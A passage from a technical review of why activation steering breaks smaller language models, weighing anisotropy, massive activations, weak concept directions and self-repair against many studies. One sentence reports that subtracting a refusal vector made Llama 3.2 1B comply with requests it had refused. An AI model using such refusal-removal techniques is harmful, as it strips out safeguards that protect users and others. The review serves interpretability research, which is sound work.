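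Jeong then added the vector after every layer, at strengths between 0.005 and 0.05 of the activation's length. The six scenarios included turning an aggressive text calm and a neutral one desperate. A separate emotion classifier detected the expected shift in 37 of 40 cases. In GPT-2, raising the strength from 0.01 to 0.02 in the aggressive scenario cut the classifier's probability of anger from 0.945 to 0.041 and raised its probability of joy from 0.001 to 0.527.

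Jeong sorted the models into three regimes. In the surgical regime, the text changed emotion and stayed coherent. In repetitive collapse, it became a string of repeated words. In the explosive regime, it became incoherent and its perplexity rose sharply. The table compares perplexity at the weakest and strongest settings.

| Model | Layers | Average cosine | Perplexity at 0.005 | Perplexity at 0.05 | Ratio | Regime |
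|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 124M | 12 | Not measured | 29.8 | 52.1 | 1.7 | Surgical |
| Gemma 3 1B, base | 26 | Not measured | 39.8 | 25.1 | 0.6 | Repetitive |
| Gemma 3 1B, instruct | 26 | 0.988 | 60.5 | 19.6 | 0.3 | Repetitive |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, base | 28 | Not measured | 78.8 | 958.8 | 12 | Explosive |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, instruct | 28 | 0.845 | 40.8 | 958.8 | 24 | Explosive |
| Gemma 2 2B, base | 26 | Not measured | 29.8 | 5.0 | 0.2 | Surgical |
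| Gemma 2 2B, instruct | 26 | Not measured | 47.5 | 41.4 | 0.9 | Surgical |
| Llama 3.2 3B, base | 28 | Not measured | 14.9 | 1,869.8 | 125 | Explosive |
| Llama 3.2 3B, instruct | 28 | 0.686 | 28.7 | 1,252.9 | 44 | Explosive |

The smallest model stayed coherent while the largest became incoherent, so size alone can't explain these results. Jeong concludes that architecture, not scale, separates the regimes.

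Anisotropy doesn't explain them well either. Only three of the steered models have a measured cosine. The least anisotropic of them, Llama 3.2, had the largest rise in perplexity, while the most anisotropic, Gemma 3, fell into repetition. These results don't rule anisotropy out, because perplexity can't show whether repetition is worse than incoherence. All three models had broken by the strongest setting, and the table doesn't show which broke first. Anisotropy may also affect the form of the collapse. A push that overwhelms x would give the later layers similar input for every prompt, which could plausibly make the model repeat one emotional word regardless of the prompt.

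GPT-2 is a further difficulty for the theory because it stayed coherent despite having a shared direction at every layer of its residual stream. The study did not measure GPT-2's anisotropy, but Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023) reported the shared direction in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*.

But the design leaves other explanations open. Pushes at successive layers accumulate, and GPT-2 has fewer than half as many layers as Llama 3.2 or Qwen2.5. If activation length stayed constant, the strongest setting would give a total dose of 0.6 in GPT-2 and 1.4 in the other two. That may be why GPT-2 stayed coherent, although it can't explain why the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 did too, with 26 layers. The vectors also came from one middle layer but were added to every layer. In SmolLM2, the average cosine between different emotions' vectors was 0.96 a quarter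 of the way through the network, 0.36 halfway through and 0.93 at the end. A vector that suits the middle layer may therefore not suit the others.

Some of the labels are doubtful too. The base version of Gemma 2 is labeled surgical, yet its perplexity fell from 29.8 to 5.0, lower than in either model that Jeong classified as repetitive, so its text may have been just as repetitive. The two Qwen models have identical perplexity at the strongest setting, which could be a coincidence or a copying error.

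The study also found that steering moved activations along the target direction by anywhere from 16 units in Llama to 7,591 in Gemma 3. Jeong attributes much of the difference to anisotropy. Activation length is a simpler explanation, because a push of 2 percent of an activation's length moves it that far along the steering direction whatever the average cosine. Activations moved 25 to 33 times as far in the base Qwen model as in the base Llama model. Bhandari and Wade found that activations were about 28 times as long in Qwen2.5 7B as in Llama 3.1 8B. A similar difference between the smaller models would account for nearly all of that gap.

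### Does anisotropy fall as models grow?

Anisotropy seems to be higher in smaller models. In a follow-up study, *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, Jeong (2026) measured it in the base and instruction-tuned versions of six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. It ranged from 0.997 in the base version of Gemma 3 1B to 0.491 in the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B. Its rank correlation was −0.88 with width and −0.82 with parameter count.

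These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. The two versions of a model usually have similar geometry, so the twelve measurements amount to roughly six independent ones. Most families appear at only one size, so the effects of family and size cannot be separated. The only comparison across sizes within a broad family shows the opposite trend, with 0.627 in Llama 3.2 3B and 0.680 in Llama 3.1 8B. This difference is smaller than the effect of changing the layer. The follow-up used layer 11 of 28 in the Llama 3.2 model, while the earlier study found 0.686 in the same model near the middle of the network.

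Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) show the effect of size more clearly in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*. They tested 21 base models from five families, with 125 million to 14 billion parameters. At each layer, they computed the average cosine between 5,000 random pairs of activations from text in ten languages. They also counted how many directions were needed to account for 98 percent of the variation around the mean, with a minimum count of two. The table gives examples from the layers where languages shared the most structure.

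| Model | Width | Average cosine | Directions for 98% of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM 560M | 1,024 | 0.86 | 20 |
| BLOOM 7.1B | 4,096 | 0.95 | 2 |
| OPT 6.7B | 4,096 | 0.99 | 3,477 |
| XGLM 4.5B | 2,048 | 0.90 | 1,702 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4,096 | 0.99 | 2 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 2,048 | 0.99 | 2 |

In nearly every model, anisotropy rose rapidly after the first layers and was high in the middle. In most families, it fell sharply in the last two layers. The larger BLOOM model was more anisotropic than the smallest one. By the √(1 − a) formula, a dose of 0.05 is 0.13 of the varying part in the smallest model and 0.22 in the larger one, so the larger model should be more fragile. In all five Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, just two directions accounted for 98 percent of the variation, even though the models' widths differ by a factor of five.

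Other measurements also suggest that anisotropy depends on model family. Jorgensen and colleagues found substantial anisotropy in GPT-J 6B and GPT-NeoX 20B but much less in Llama 2 at 7 and 13 billion parameters. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) reports average cosine similarities of around 0.2 for its Llama and Mistral models and around 0.8 for Pythia. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports values above 0.90 for unrelated questions in several Qwen-family models. The Llama figure of 0.2 is far below Jeong's 0.68, perhaps because Jeong used short factual sentences with very similar structure. Absolute values are therefore hard to compare across studies, but Jeong's data also show the contrast between Llama and Qwen.

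Model size has one clear effect on anisotropy, but it appears in very small models and at the last layer, which is not the one that matters for interventions. Godey and colleagues measured anisotropy in the GPT-2, OPT, Pythia and Gemma families and found it in most layers at every scale. The models split into two groups only at the last layer, where some were strongly anisotropic and the others had activations spread almost evenly across directions. In Pythia, the strongly anisotropic models were those with 160 million parameters or fewer. Their anisotropy rose abruptly during training, at about the point where their predictions began to get worse.

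Godey and colleagues link this decline to the narrow width of small models, which limits how many different predictions the output table can express. They found that performance dropped noticeably once they restricted the table to fewer than about 1,000 independent directions. But the 3-billion-parameter models that broke under rotation have widths of 2,048 and 3,072, well above that limit. Most steering experiments also intervene long before the last layer.

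A highly anisotropic model can still perform well. In Holmström and colleagues' tests, Qwen3 and SmolLM3 were the most anisotropic families and also the best at applying what they had learned from English training examples to other languages.

Those tests also show a limit of the derivation, which treats all of x as useful information. In Qwen3 8B, at the layers where two directions held almost all the variation, a simple classifier could not identify a text's language from those two directions, but it was right at least 96 percent of the time using the remaining ones. The information that a push disturbs may therefore occupy much less of the activation than √(1 − a) implies. A few very long activations could also produce most of the measured variation, in which case the figure would be a poor guide to a typical token.

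The theory is still easy to test. Wu and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B wrote fluently at a dose of 0.2 but repeated itself at 0.35. With an average cosine of 0.680, those doses are 0.35 and 0.62 times the size of the part that varies between activations. If collapse depends on that ratio, a Qwen3 model with an average cosine of 0.99 should break at a dose of about 0.035 to 0.062. Wu and colleagues scored Qwen3 only at doses of 0.25 and above, so the test would be to apply a short series of weaker pushes and check whether the text stays coherent. It would need the average cosine from the layer that receives the push.

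### Extreme activations may protect larger models

A common component could also make a model more stable. For example, a neuron with a ReLU is on only when its input is positive. If the common component contributes 10 to the input and the text adds or subtracts up to 2, an intervention that lowers the input by 3 can't switch the neuron off. If the common component contributes only 1, the same intervention often can.

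In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) prove that a large enough extreme activation in a simplified residual network keeps every neuron at least a chosen distance from its switching point. The proof requires each neuron's weight on the extreme entry to be large enough that its other weights can't cancel the effect.

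They then tested the idea in trained models. As Pythia 1.4B trained, the growth of its extreme activations closely tracked its resistance to small adversarial changes in the token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer. They also set the largest entries to zero in Pythia 160M. In the table, consistency is the share of predictions that stayed the same under attack, and the last column counts the switching points close to the model's activations.

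| Pythia 160M | Accuracy | Consistency | Nearby switching points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 41.2% | 6.6% | 2,483 |
| Six largest entries set to zero | 21.1% | 1.0% | 3,256 |
| Six random entries set to zero | 40.6% | 6.1% | 2,518 |

Removing the extreme entries made the model less stable, the opposite of what the anisotropy theory would suggest. But it also halved the model's accuracy, so the instability could be a symptom of general damage. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) found that zeroing such entries greatly worsened perplexity in some models and barely affected others, with no clear way to predict which models would be affected.

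This mechanism does vary with size in the direction that would explain why smaller models break more often. Fahradyan and colleagues found that extreme activations grow with model size in Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3. *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025) also found growth across Pythia models, though it levelled off past a certain size. If extreme activations protect against steering as well as adversarial inputs, they would let larger models tolerate stronger steering.

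That remains a hypothesis. Tiny input changes chosen to cause errors differ from a large push at a middle layer, and the proof leaves out normalisation. Under RMSNorm, if an entry grows from 1,000 to 10,000 while the rest of the activation also grows tenfold, the next block gets no extra protection. Protection depends on the share of the activation's length that the extreme entries occupy, and the raw magnitudes do not show whether that share grows with model size.

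### Centring and whitening

Researchers often correct for anisotropy by subtracting the average activation, which is called centring. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) points out that centring does not change a difference-of-means vector, because subtracting one mean from the other already cancels the shared offset.

Centring matters when an experimenter has examples of the target behaviour but no opposite to subtract, because the average of those examples is mostly the mean activation, μ. In a model with an average cosine of 0.9, μ makes up about 0.95 of an activation's length. If the concept contributes 0.1, a push along the uncentred average with a dose of 0.5 moves the activation only about 0.05 toward the concept. The experimenter might then raise the dose until the output collapses and conclude that the model is fragile, when most of the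 push was along μ.

Jorgensen and colleagues tested a remedy called centring, which subtracts the average activation for a sample of general training text. Without centring, vectors for fantasy, science fiction and sports stories in GPT-2 XL all pointed most strongly to the same words, such as "unthinkable" and "enormous". After centring, the top words included "enchanted" for fantasy and "interstellar" for science fiction. They also steered GPT-J 6B to perform six simple tasks, including naming capitals and translating into French. At layer 15, centring raised accuracy from 29.2 to 45.7 percent, with most of the gain coming from those two tasks.

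Centring clearly improved steerability, but not at every layer. The differences in anisotropy between layers also did not seem to predict how much centring helped, which is surprising if anisotropy was the problem.

Whitening goes further by also rescaling the activation space so that every direction varies equally. *Keep Calm and Avoid Harmful Content* (2025) gives a standard form:

ψ(h) = U Λ^(−1/2) Uᵀ (h − μ)

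The columns of U are the main directions of variation, and Λ holds the variance along each. Without whitening, a push of length 10 is two standard deviations along a direction with a standard deviation of 5, but twenty along one with a standard deviation of 0.5. Two pushes with equal doses could therefore differ greatly in how far they take the model from its normal activations. After whitening, a push of a given length is the same number of standard deviations in any direction.

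*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* uses a related correction, which accounts for how activations vary within each set of examples when building a vector. The researchers tested it by planting an unrelated topic unevenly in the examples. Their method's score on the steering benchmark AxBench fell by 12 percent, compared with 46 percent for a simpler method. This is evidence that the correction gives cleaner vectors, but it doesn't show that a model can be steered more strongly before it breaks.

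To test whether anisotropy itself lowers tolerance, researchers could train two models of the same size on the same data, one with an optimiser that suppresses anisotropy. Holmström and colleagues suggest using such an optimiser, Coupled Adam, in a similar experiment on languages. If the less anisotropic model tolerated a larger dose relative to h but the same dose relative to x, the √(1 − a) account would be right.

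## Weak concept directions that need larger pushes

Small models might break because their steering vectors are poor, even if they tolerate large pushes as well as larger models do. If a small model represents a concept less cleanly, the estimated direction points partly at something else. The experimenter then needs a larger push to get the same effect, which breaks the model.

According to this explanation, smaller models break because they are harder to steer and so need larger pushes, not because they tolerate a given push less well. This fits experiments that tuned the strength for each model, such as *Mind the Performance Gap*, where the 8-billion-parameter model lost more than twice as much coherence as a larger model for a similar gain in style. It fits Vu and Nguyen's rotation tests less well, because every model received the same angles. The 3-billion-parameter models broke even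 though nobody pushed them harder to make up for a weak direction.

### A direction that is half right

Let t be the direction of length 1 that the model really uses for a concept, and let s be the estimated direction, at an angle φ to t. Then s splits into two parts:

s = cos φ · t + sin φ · u

Here u is a direction perpendicular to t and unrelated to the concept. A push of length α along s moves the activation by α cos φ along t and α sin φ along u. If the behaviour requires a movement of β along t, the push must have length β / cos φ, which also moves the activation by β tan φ along u.

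Suppose the behaviour requires a movement of 10 and the cosine between s and t is 0.5. The push must then be 20 long, twice what a perfect direction would need. Its off-target part, which does only harm, is 17.3 long, or 1.7 times the length of the useful part.

| Cosine with the true direction | Push needed | Off-target part | Added error, perfect direction = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
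| 0.9 | 11.1 | 4.8 | 1.2 |
| 0.7 | 14.3 | 10.2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 17.3 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 40 | 38.7 | 16 |

The last column is based on the result of Taimeskhanov and colleagues that prediction error grows with the square of the push's size when the push is small, and on the assumption that all directions are equally harmful.

A weak direction can leave no usable range of doses. Suppose two models both collapse at a dose of 0.35, and a behaviour requires a dose of 0.2 along t. The first model's direction matches t exactly, so a dose of 0.2 works. The second model's direction has a cosine of 0.5 with t, so it needs a dose of 0.4 and collapses before reaching it, although it is no more fragile than the first.

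### Measuring the quality of a direction

Nobody can look up t in a real language model, so researchers rely on indirect measures. One is how well the direction separates texts that show the behaviour from texts that don't. The experimenter projects both sets of activations onto the steering vector and computes the discriminability index:

d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √((σ₊² + σ₋²) / 2)

Here m₊ and m₋ are the averages of the two sets along the vector, and σ₊ and σ₋ are their standard deviations. If the averages are 2 apart and both standard deviations are 0.5, d′ is 4 and the sets barely overlap. If both standard deviations are 2 instead, d′ is 1. In that case, if the scores in each set follow a bell curve, a random positive text scores higher than a random negative one only about 76 percent of the time.

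Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, use a signal-to-noise ratio that counts variation in every dimension:

R = ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖² / (V₊ + V₋)

V₊ and V₋ are the variances of the two sets, each summed over all dimensions.

Another measure is agreement, the average cosine between the steering vector and the individual differences averaged to make it. In the thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Joschka Braun studied 36 behaviours in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. The individual differences were on average about twice as long as the steering vector for the most steerable behaviours, and more than four times as long for the least steerable. The vector is shorter because differences that point in different directions partly cancel when averaged. If all the differences had the same length,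 the average cosine would be the inverse of this ratio, about 0.5 for the most steerable behaviours and under 0.25 for the least.

A third approach is to check whether the output layer can decode the concept. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Jayadev Billa applied the model's final normalisation and output table to the activations from each layer, as if that layer were the last. Readability is the share of prompts for which the right answer, such as "France" after "Paris is the capital of", then gets the highest score.

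Readability is a stricter test than whether a trained classifier can find the concept. In Gemma 2 2B, such classifiers were more than 93 percent accurate at every layer, yet steering at early layers had no effect. A wide activation space nearly always contains some direction that separates two sets of examples. Braun found that behaviours whose examples overlapped along the steering vector separated fully along a direction fitted to separate them. This is weak evidence that the model had a clean direction that the steering vector missed, because a flat boundary can separate almost any 1,000 points in 4,096 dimensions.

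### How well the measures predict steering

All three measures predict which behaviours steer well. Billa compared up to 24 pairs of opposed concepts, such as Europe and Asia, in each of five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The rank correlation between a concept's peak readability and its largest steering effect was 0.86 to 0.91. Some of this correlation comes from concepts that were unreadable and also didn't steer. Among concepts with readability above 0.1, the correlation was about 0.5 in Pythia 2.8B and Gemma 2 2B, and 0.84 to 0.93 in the other three models.

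Bhattarai and Alhanai tested 38 datasets on personas, truthfulness and safety in six models. They defined steerability as the change in the model's preference between two answers per unit of the steering multiplier. The table gives the linear correlation between steerability and two of the measures.

| Models | Signal-to-noise ratio, smaller and larger model | Agreement, smaller and larger model |
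|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B and 14B | 0.81 and 0.77 | 0.78 and 0.70 |
| Gemma 3 4B and 12B | 0.81 and 0.82 | 0.82 and 0.81 |
| Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B | 0.75 and 0.69 | 0.68 and 0.63 |

Across all six models, the signal-to-noise ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability, so it accounts for about 58 percent of the variation. The measures predict steerability about equally well in small and large models. Showing that small models have worse directions would require comparing the values of the measures between small and large models. The study scored only multiple-choice answers and did not test fluency.

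To test what the signal-to-noise ratio measures, Bhattarai and Alhanai built artificial activations from overlapping features, so they knew the true direction. The ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the cosine between the estimated and true directions. Its correlation was −0.33 with the number of other active features and −0.01 with the largest overlap between features. Weak directions are therefore a separate explanation from superposition, at least in this artificial setting.

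Vector length may inflate some of these correlations. The signal-to-noise ratio rises with the length of the difference between the means. If researchers don't rescale the vectors, the push from each unit of the multiplier rises with that length too. *Genesis Steering* found lengths from 2.4 to 5.4 among refusal vectors for Llama 3.1 8B alone. In Braun's data, the more steerable behaviours also had longer individual differences. A measure that predicts the effect per multiple of the raw vector doesn't necessarily predict the effect per unit of dose, which is what matters for this explanation.

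Agreement can also be high for the wrong reason. Braun tried seven kinds of training prompt, some of which told the model to show or avoid the behaviour. When the prompts had an instruction and no prewritten answer, the vector from ten pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the vector from 500 pairs for most behaviours. The differences agreed closely, perhaps because every pair contained the same contrast between instructions, but these vectors steered no better than the others. Steering moved the answer the wrong way on about a third of test questions, ranging from 3 to 50 percent across behaviours.

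Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, report that vectors for the same behaviour, derived from different kinds of prompt, had pairwise cosines of 0.07 to 0.86. Two vectors with a cosine of 0.07 are 86 degrees apart, so if the behaviour has a single true direction, at least one of them is 43 degrees or more away from it, a cosine of 0.73 or less. Since such vectors steered about equally well, either both were far from the true direction or several directions can produce the same behaviour, in which case assuming a single true direction is a simplification.

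### Noise from too few examples

A vector can miss its target because the experimenter used too few examples. With n independent examples in each set, the noise in the difference of means has a squared length of about (V₊ + V₋) / n. In a wide model nearly all of it lies at right angles to the true difference, so the expected cosine between the two is roughly:

cos φ ≈ 1 / √(1 + 1/(nR))

R is the signal-to-noise ratio, computed here from the true means. Suppose R is 0.1 in a large model and 0.01 in a small one.

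| Examples per set | Cosine, large model | Cosine, small model | Extra push the small model needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.30 | 135% |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 35% |
| 1,000 | 0.995 | 0.95 | 4% |

The small model would look much harder to steer in an experiment with ten examples, but the difference would almost disappear with a thousand. Studies that build vectors from a handful of sentences are therefore the most likely to show this size effect. More examples don't help if the two sets of texts differ in some unwanted way, because the vector then converges on the wrong direction.

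### Are directions worse in small models?

The explanation needs direction quality to rise with model size. Billa measured this in five Pythia models, using 23 of the concept pairs.

| | 160M | 410M | 1B | 2.8B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average peak readability | 0.055 | 0.075 | 0.087 | 0.111 | 0.118 |
| Concepts counted as steerable | 5 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Average rise in the target's probability | 0.011 | 0.038 | 0.022 | 0.030 | 0.037 |
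| Correlation of readability with effect | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

Readability rises with each increase in model size, though only slightly after 2.8 billion parameters. The number of steerable concepts levels off at the same point, but this isn't independent evidence, because Billa counts a concept as steerable when its readability exceeds 0.1, regardless of the effect of steering.

The measured effect supports the explanation less. It is about 3.4 times as large in the biggest model as in the smallest, but the whole increase occurs between 160 and 410 million parameters, and the effect is slightly larger at 410 million than at 6.9 billion. The effect is also measured as a change in probability and produced with raw vectors, both of which cause measurement problems.

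Readability partly reflects what a model knows. Across five types of question in Gemma 2 2B, readability was between 0.47 and 0.95 on prompts the model answered correctly and at most 0.17 on prompts it got wrong. A small Pythia model may score low because it often doesn't know the answer, and we can infer little from that about how cleanly it represents a behaviour such as refusal.

Results from other model families also count against a general rule that smaller models have weaker concept directions. In the audit by Wu and colleagues, Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters had average effects of +11.0, +13.1 and +11.0 at their best settings. In these models, 92, 96 and 83 percent of concepts passed all the controls, so the smallest model's directions were at least as specific as those of the 8-billion-parameter model. The Phi models showed a larger effect at 3.8 billion parameters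 (+29.4) than at 14 billion (+17.8). Jeong's emotion vectors were no better separated in larger models. These comparisons don't show how strong a push each model needed, so a small model could still have needed a stronger one.

Very small models can also have a workable direction. Billa subtracted a refusal vector at layer 13 of Llama 3.2 1B. At a multiplier of 0.5, the model complied with requests it had refused, and at 2 and above, its answers became repetitive. At layer 0, a multiplier of 0.5 changed nothing.

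### Does the damage follow the dose?

There is good evidence from one model for the last step of the explanation, that a stronger push does more harm whichever concept it targets. Billa measured how much each steering vector changed Gemma 2 2B's predictions on 50 unrelated prompts, using KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Across 27 concepts, the size of this change had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the vector's length.

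An inefficient direction can cause more side effects, as two of the concepts show. A vector for mammals and birds, 58 units long, raised the target's probability by 0.132 and changed unrelated predictions by 0.010. A vector for solids and liquids raised its target's probability by a similar amount, 0.146, but it was about twice as long, at 117 units, and changed unrelated predictions more than five times as much, by 0.056.

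More readable concepts also tended to produce a larger effect for the same disturbance, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.65 in Gemma 2 2B, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and Pythia 2.8B. A comparison across model sizes is still missing. If weak directions explain why small models break, the effect per unit of disturbance should rise from the smallest Pythia model to the largest.

### Random directions as a test

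If weak concept directions are the only reason small models break, models of all sizes should tolerate equally large pushes along a random vector, since it doesn't represent a concept. If small models break under smaller random pushes than large models do, at least part of the cause is that they tolerate pushes less well in general.

Several studies use random vectors, but usually to show that a real vector's effect is specific. Wu and colleagues did this in models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters, checking whether random vectors raised the target words but not whether they harmed the output. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, tried random directions in a study of Llama models with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Their method learns how strongly to push at each token and layer. Even random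 directions could then steer on several tasks, though generally less well than real ones. Because training sets the strength, the experiment doesn't compare models at a fixed strength.

*Steering the Language Axis* comes closest to testing this explanation across model sizes. It compared steering vectors with random vectors of the same length in selected models from a set with about 1 to 27 billion parameters. In Qwen 3.5 2B, a vector meant to switch answers from English to Chinese raised the share of Chinese characters to 99 percent, while a random vector raised it to 3 percent. Some larger Qwen models, however, drifted noticeably from Chinese to English under random pushes. If that drift is a sign of damage, the larger models were more sensitive, which neither this explanation nor the general claim about small models predicts. But the comparison scored only the language of the answers.

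None of these experiments reports general damage from random vectors at several sizes of one family, so the prediction appears to be untested.

The existing controls provide some evidence about another assumption, that the off-target part of a weak vector does harm. The random vectors in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* left perplexity near normal. If they had the same length as the real vectors, random error in a direction would be fairly harmless, and an off-target part would do much damage only if it contained other real features.

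Older evidence is less clear. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) found that adding a random vector of the same length as an ordinary anger vector did not visibly change the kind of text GPT-2 XL wrote, but adding one ten times as long did. However, the random vector changed the model's output tokens more than the anger vector did.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) tested the off-target part more directly in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. They added a random perpendicular vector of length 1 to steering vectors for five traits in Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. The trait scores hardly changed, with average differences of 0.13 and 0.12 standard deviations. They conclude that many different vectors are interchangeable.

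The added vector may have been too short to matter. If the Llama trait vectors were about as long as the refusal vectors in *Genesis Steering*, the combined vector had a cosine of 0.92 to 0.98 with the original, so the steering direction barely changed. Activations in Qwen2.5 7B have a length of about 267, and if those in the 3-billion-parameter model are similar, the added vector was a dose of 0.004 relative to activation length. Venkatesh and Kurapath found that two Llama sentiment vectors with a cosine of −0.54 gave similar scores, which may mean that neither changed the sentiment much. They measured traits rather than fluency, so we can't tell from their results how much harm an off-target push does.

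A better experiment would deliberately degrade a good steering vector. Researchers could take a 7-billion-parameter model that stays coherent under steering, mix a perpendicular vector into its steering vector until the cosine with the original is 0.5, and increase the steering strength until the target behaviour returns to its former level. They would run the test once with random perpendicular vectors and once with perpendicular vectors for unrelated concepts. If the model then collapsed as the 3-billion-parameter model of its family does, a weak direction could produce the size effect on its own. If it stayed coherent at twice the steering strength, the smaller model must have some other weakness.

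## Recovery and collapse after the push

Whether a model breaks also depends on what it computes after the push. Within a single pass, later layers can shrink or enlarge the disturbance. The token the model then produces becomes part of the input to the next pass, so one odd word can lead to more odd words or to a correction.

If larger models recover better, they should withstand stronger pushes and also respond less to weak ones. Some evidence supports this, but the most direct evidence comes from a single large model, and instruction tuning can produce differences that look like effects of size.

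### Self-repair after a removal

The clearest evidence of recovery comes from experiments that remove part of a model. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family as it completed 1,209 factual statements. They removed one attention block's contribution by replacing its output with its output for a different prompt, then measured the score of the model's top-ranked next token. A later attention block often contributed more to that score than before. Late multilayer perceptrons, which normally lower the top-ranked token's score, also lowered it less. For removals at middle layers, the two changes together restored about 70 percent of the lost score.

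That experiment covered only one model size. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads from several models, including Pythia models from 160 million parameters and a 7-billion-parameter Llama. They define self-repair as the difference between two changes:

self-repair = (actual change in the correct token's score) − (change in the head's direct contribution)

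If a head contributes 0.5 to the score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair made up the other 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair across model sizes and families, but they don't claim it grows with size. The amount varied a lot between tokens, and sometimes self-repair more than made up for the loss, so removing a head improved the prediction.

Part of this repair comes from normalisation, which wouldn't help against steering. By a rough estimate, normalisation alone made up for about 30 percent of a head's direct contribution. Removing a head's output tends to shorten the residual stream vector, and normalisation then scales up everything that is left. Adding a steering vector usually lengthens it, so normalisation scales down the original content. A model that recovers well when a head is removed could therefore still break under steering.

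### Correction by the next layer

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found a kind of correction on ordinary text, without any intervention. They compared the vectors that different layers add to the residual stream, averaged over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), each layer in roughly the first two-thirds of the network partly reversed what the previous layer had added. The average cosine between neighbouring contributions was about −0.2. Layers further apart didn't oppose each other like this. Models learn this pattern during pretraining. In OLMo 7B, it was absent 5 percent of the way through training and visible by 21 percent.

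Patrawala and colleagues then scaled one layer's contribution from zero to double its normal size, and the next layer's opposing correction grew roughly in proportion. Beyond double, the correction began to weaken, and they suggest that this is why steering often needs such large pushes.

The correction is also selective. If the next layer responds to a small disturbance Δ by adding λΔ, what remains is:

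Δ′ = (1 + λ)Δ

For the strongest components of a layer's output, λ clustered around −1 and 0.5. A disturbance of length 10 would disappear at λ = −1 and grow to 15 at λ = 0.5, so two steering vectors of equal length could have very different effects.

There must be a limit to how much later layers can cancel. Taimeskhanov and colleagues write the final activation after a push at one layer as:

h(final) = h + αv + R(α)

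R(α) is the sum of everything the later layers add. Each of those layers works on a normalised copy of the residual stream, so its output is bounded however long the push is. R(α) might cancel a short push, but it can't cancel an arbitrarily long one. This could be one reason collapse is often abrupt.

This evidence doesn't show that large models correct more than small ones. Patrawala and colleagues report the pattern at different model scales but don't compare how large a push each size can correct. Two families, GPT-2 and Phi, lack the pattern, and the evidence from them is mixed. The smallest GPT-2 stayed coherent throughout Jeong's emotion tests, so a model can tolerate steering without this mechanism. The Phi models had some of the larger steering effects in the audit by Wu and colleagues, as we would expect if they correct weakly, but the audit included only two Phi models.

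### Stable regions and sudden jumps

Small disturbances often have almost no effect on the output until they cross a threshold. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, took pairs of prompts such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence ending in "was in". They took the last token's activation after the first layer for each prompt, A and B, and replaced A with points on the line between them:

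h(t) = A + t(B − A), with t from 0 to 1

For dissimilar prompts, the final activation barely changed near either end of the line (the stable regions) but jumped somewhere in between.

In tests on 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jump was steeper in larger models, both in OLMo (1 and 7 billion parameters) and in Qwen2 (0.5 to 7 billion). It also became steeper as training went on. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families, though not in Gemma.

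This is some of the best evidence that recovery within a pass varies with size, but a steeper jump isn't the same thing as a wider stable region. Suppose the output changes along an S-shaped curve centred on t = 0.5 in two models, and the curve is three times as steep in the larger one:

| Position on the line | Change in the smaller model | Change in the larger model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 12% | 0.2% |
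| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 73% | 95% |

The larger model seems more robust at 0.3 and more fragile at 0.6, although both models have the same threshold. The threshold would have to be higher in larger models to explain why small models break sooner, and the steepness measurements don't test that.

The direction of the disturbance matters as well. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotated activations at an early layer of six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters and looked for the angle at which the activation near the end of the network changed sharply. Mixtures of two concept directions had to go further than either direction alone. They describe the difference with an exponent p, where p = 2 means that mixing makes no difference. For an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions, the sideways displacement must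 be larger by a factor of:

2^(1/2 − 1/p)

In Gemma 2 9B, the average p was 2.42 for concept directions, which gives a factor of 1.06. For random directions, p was about 2.03, which gives a factor of nearly 1.

The 6 percent difference is small, but if the same formula held for larger mixtures, it would grow with the number of directions, reaching a factor of about 1.5 at 100. This is only an extrapolation, because the experiment mixed two directions at a time. It might help explain why random vectors, which contain a little of very many features, tend to do less harm than real steering vectors of the same length.

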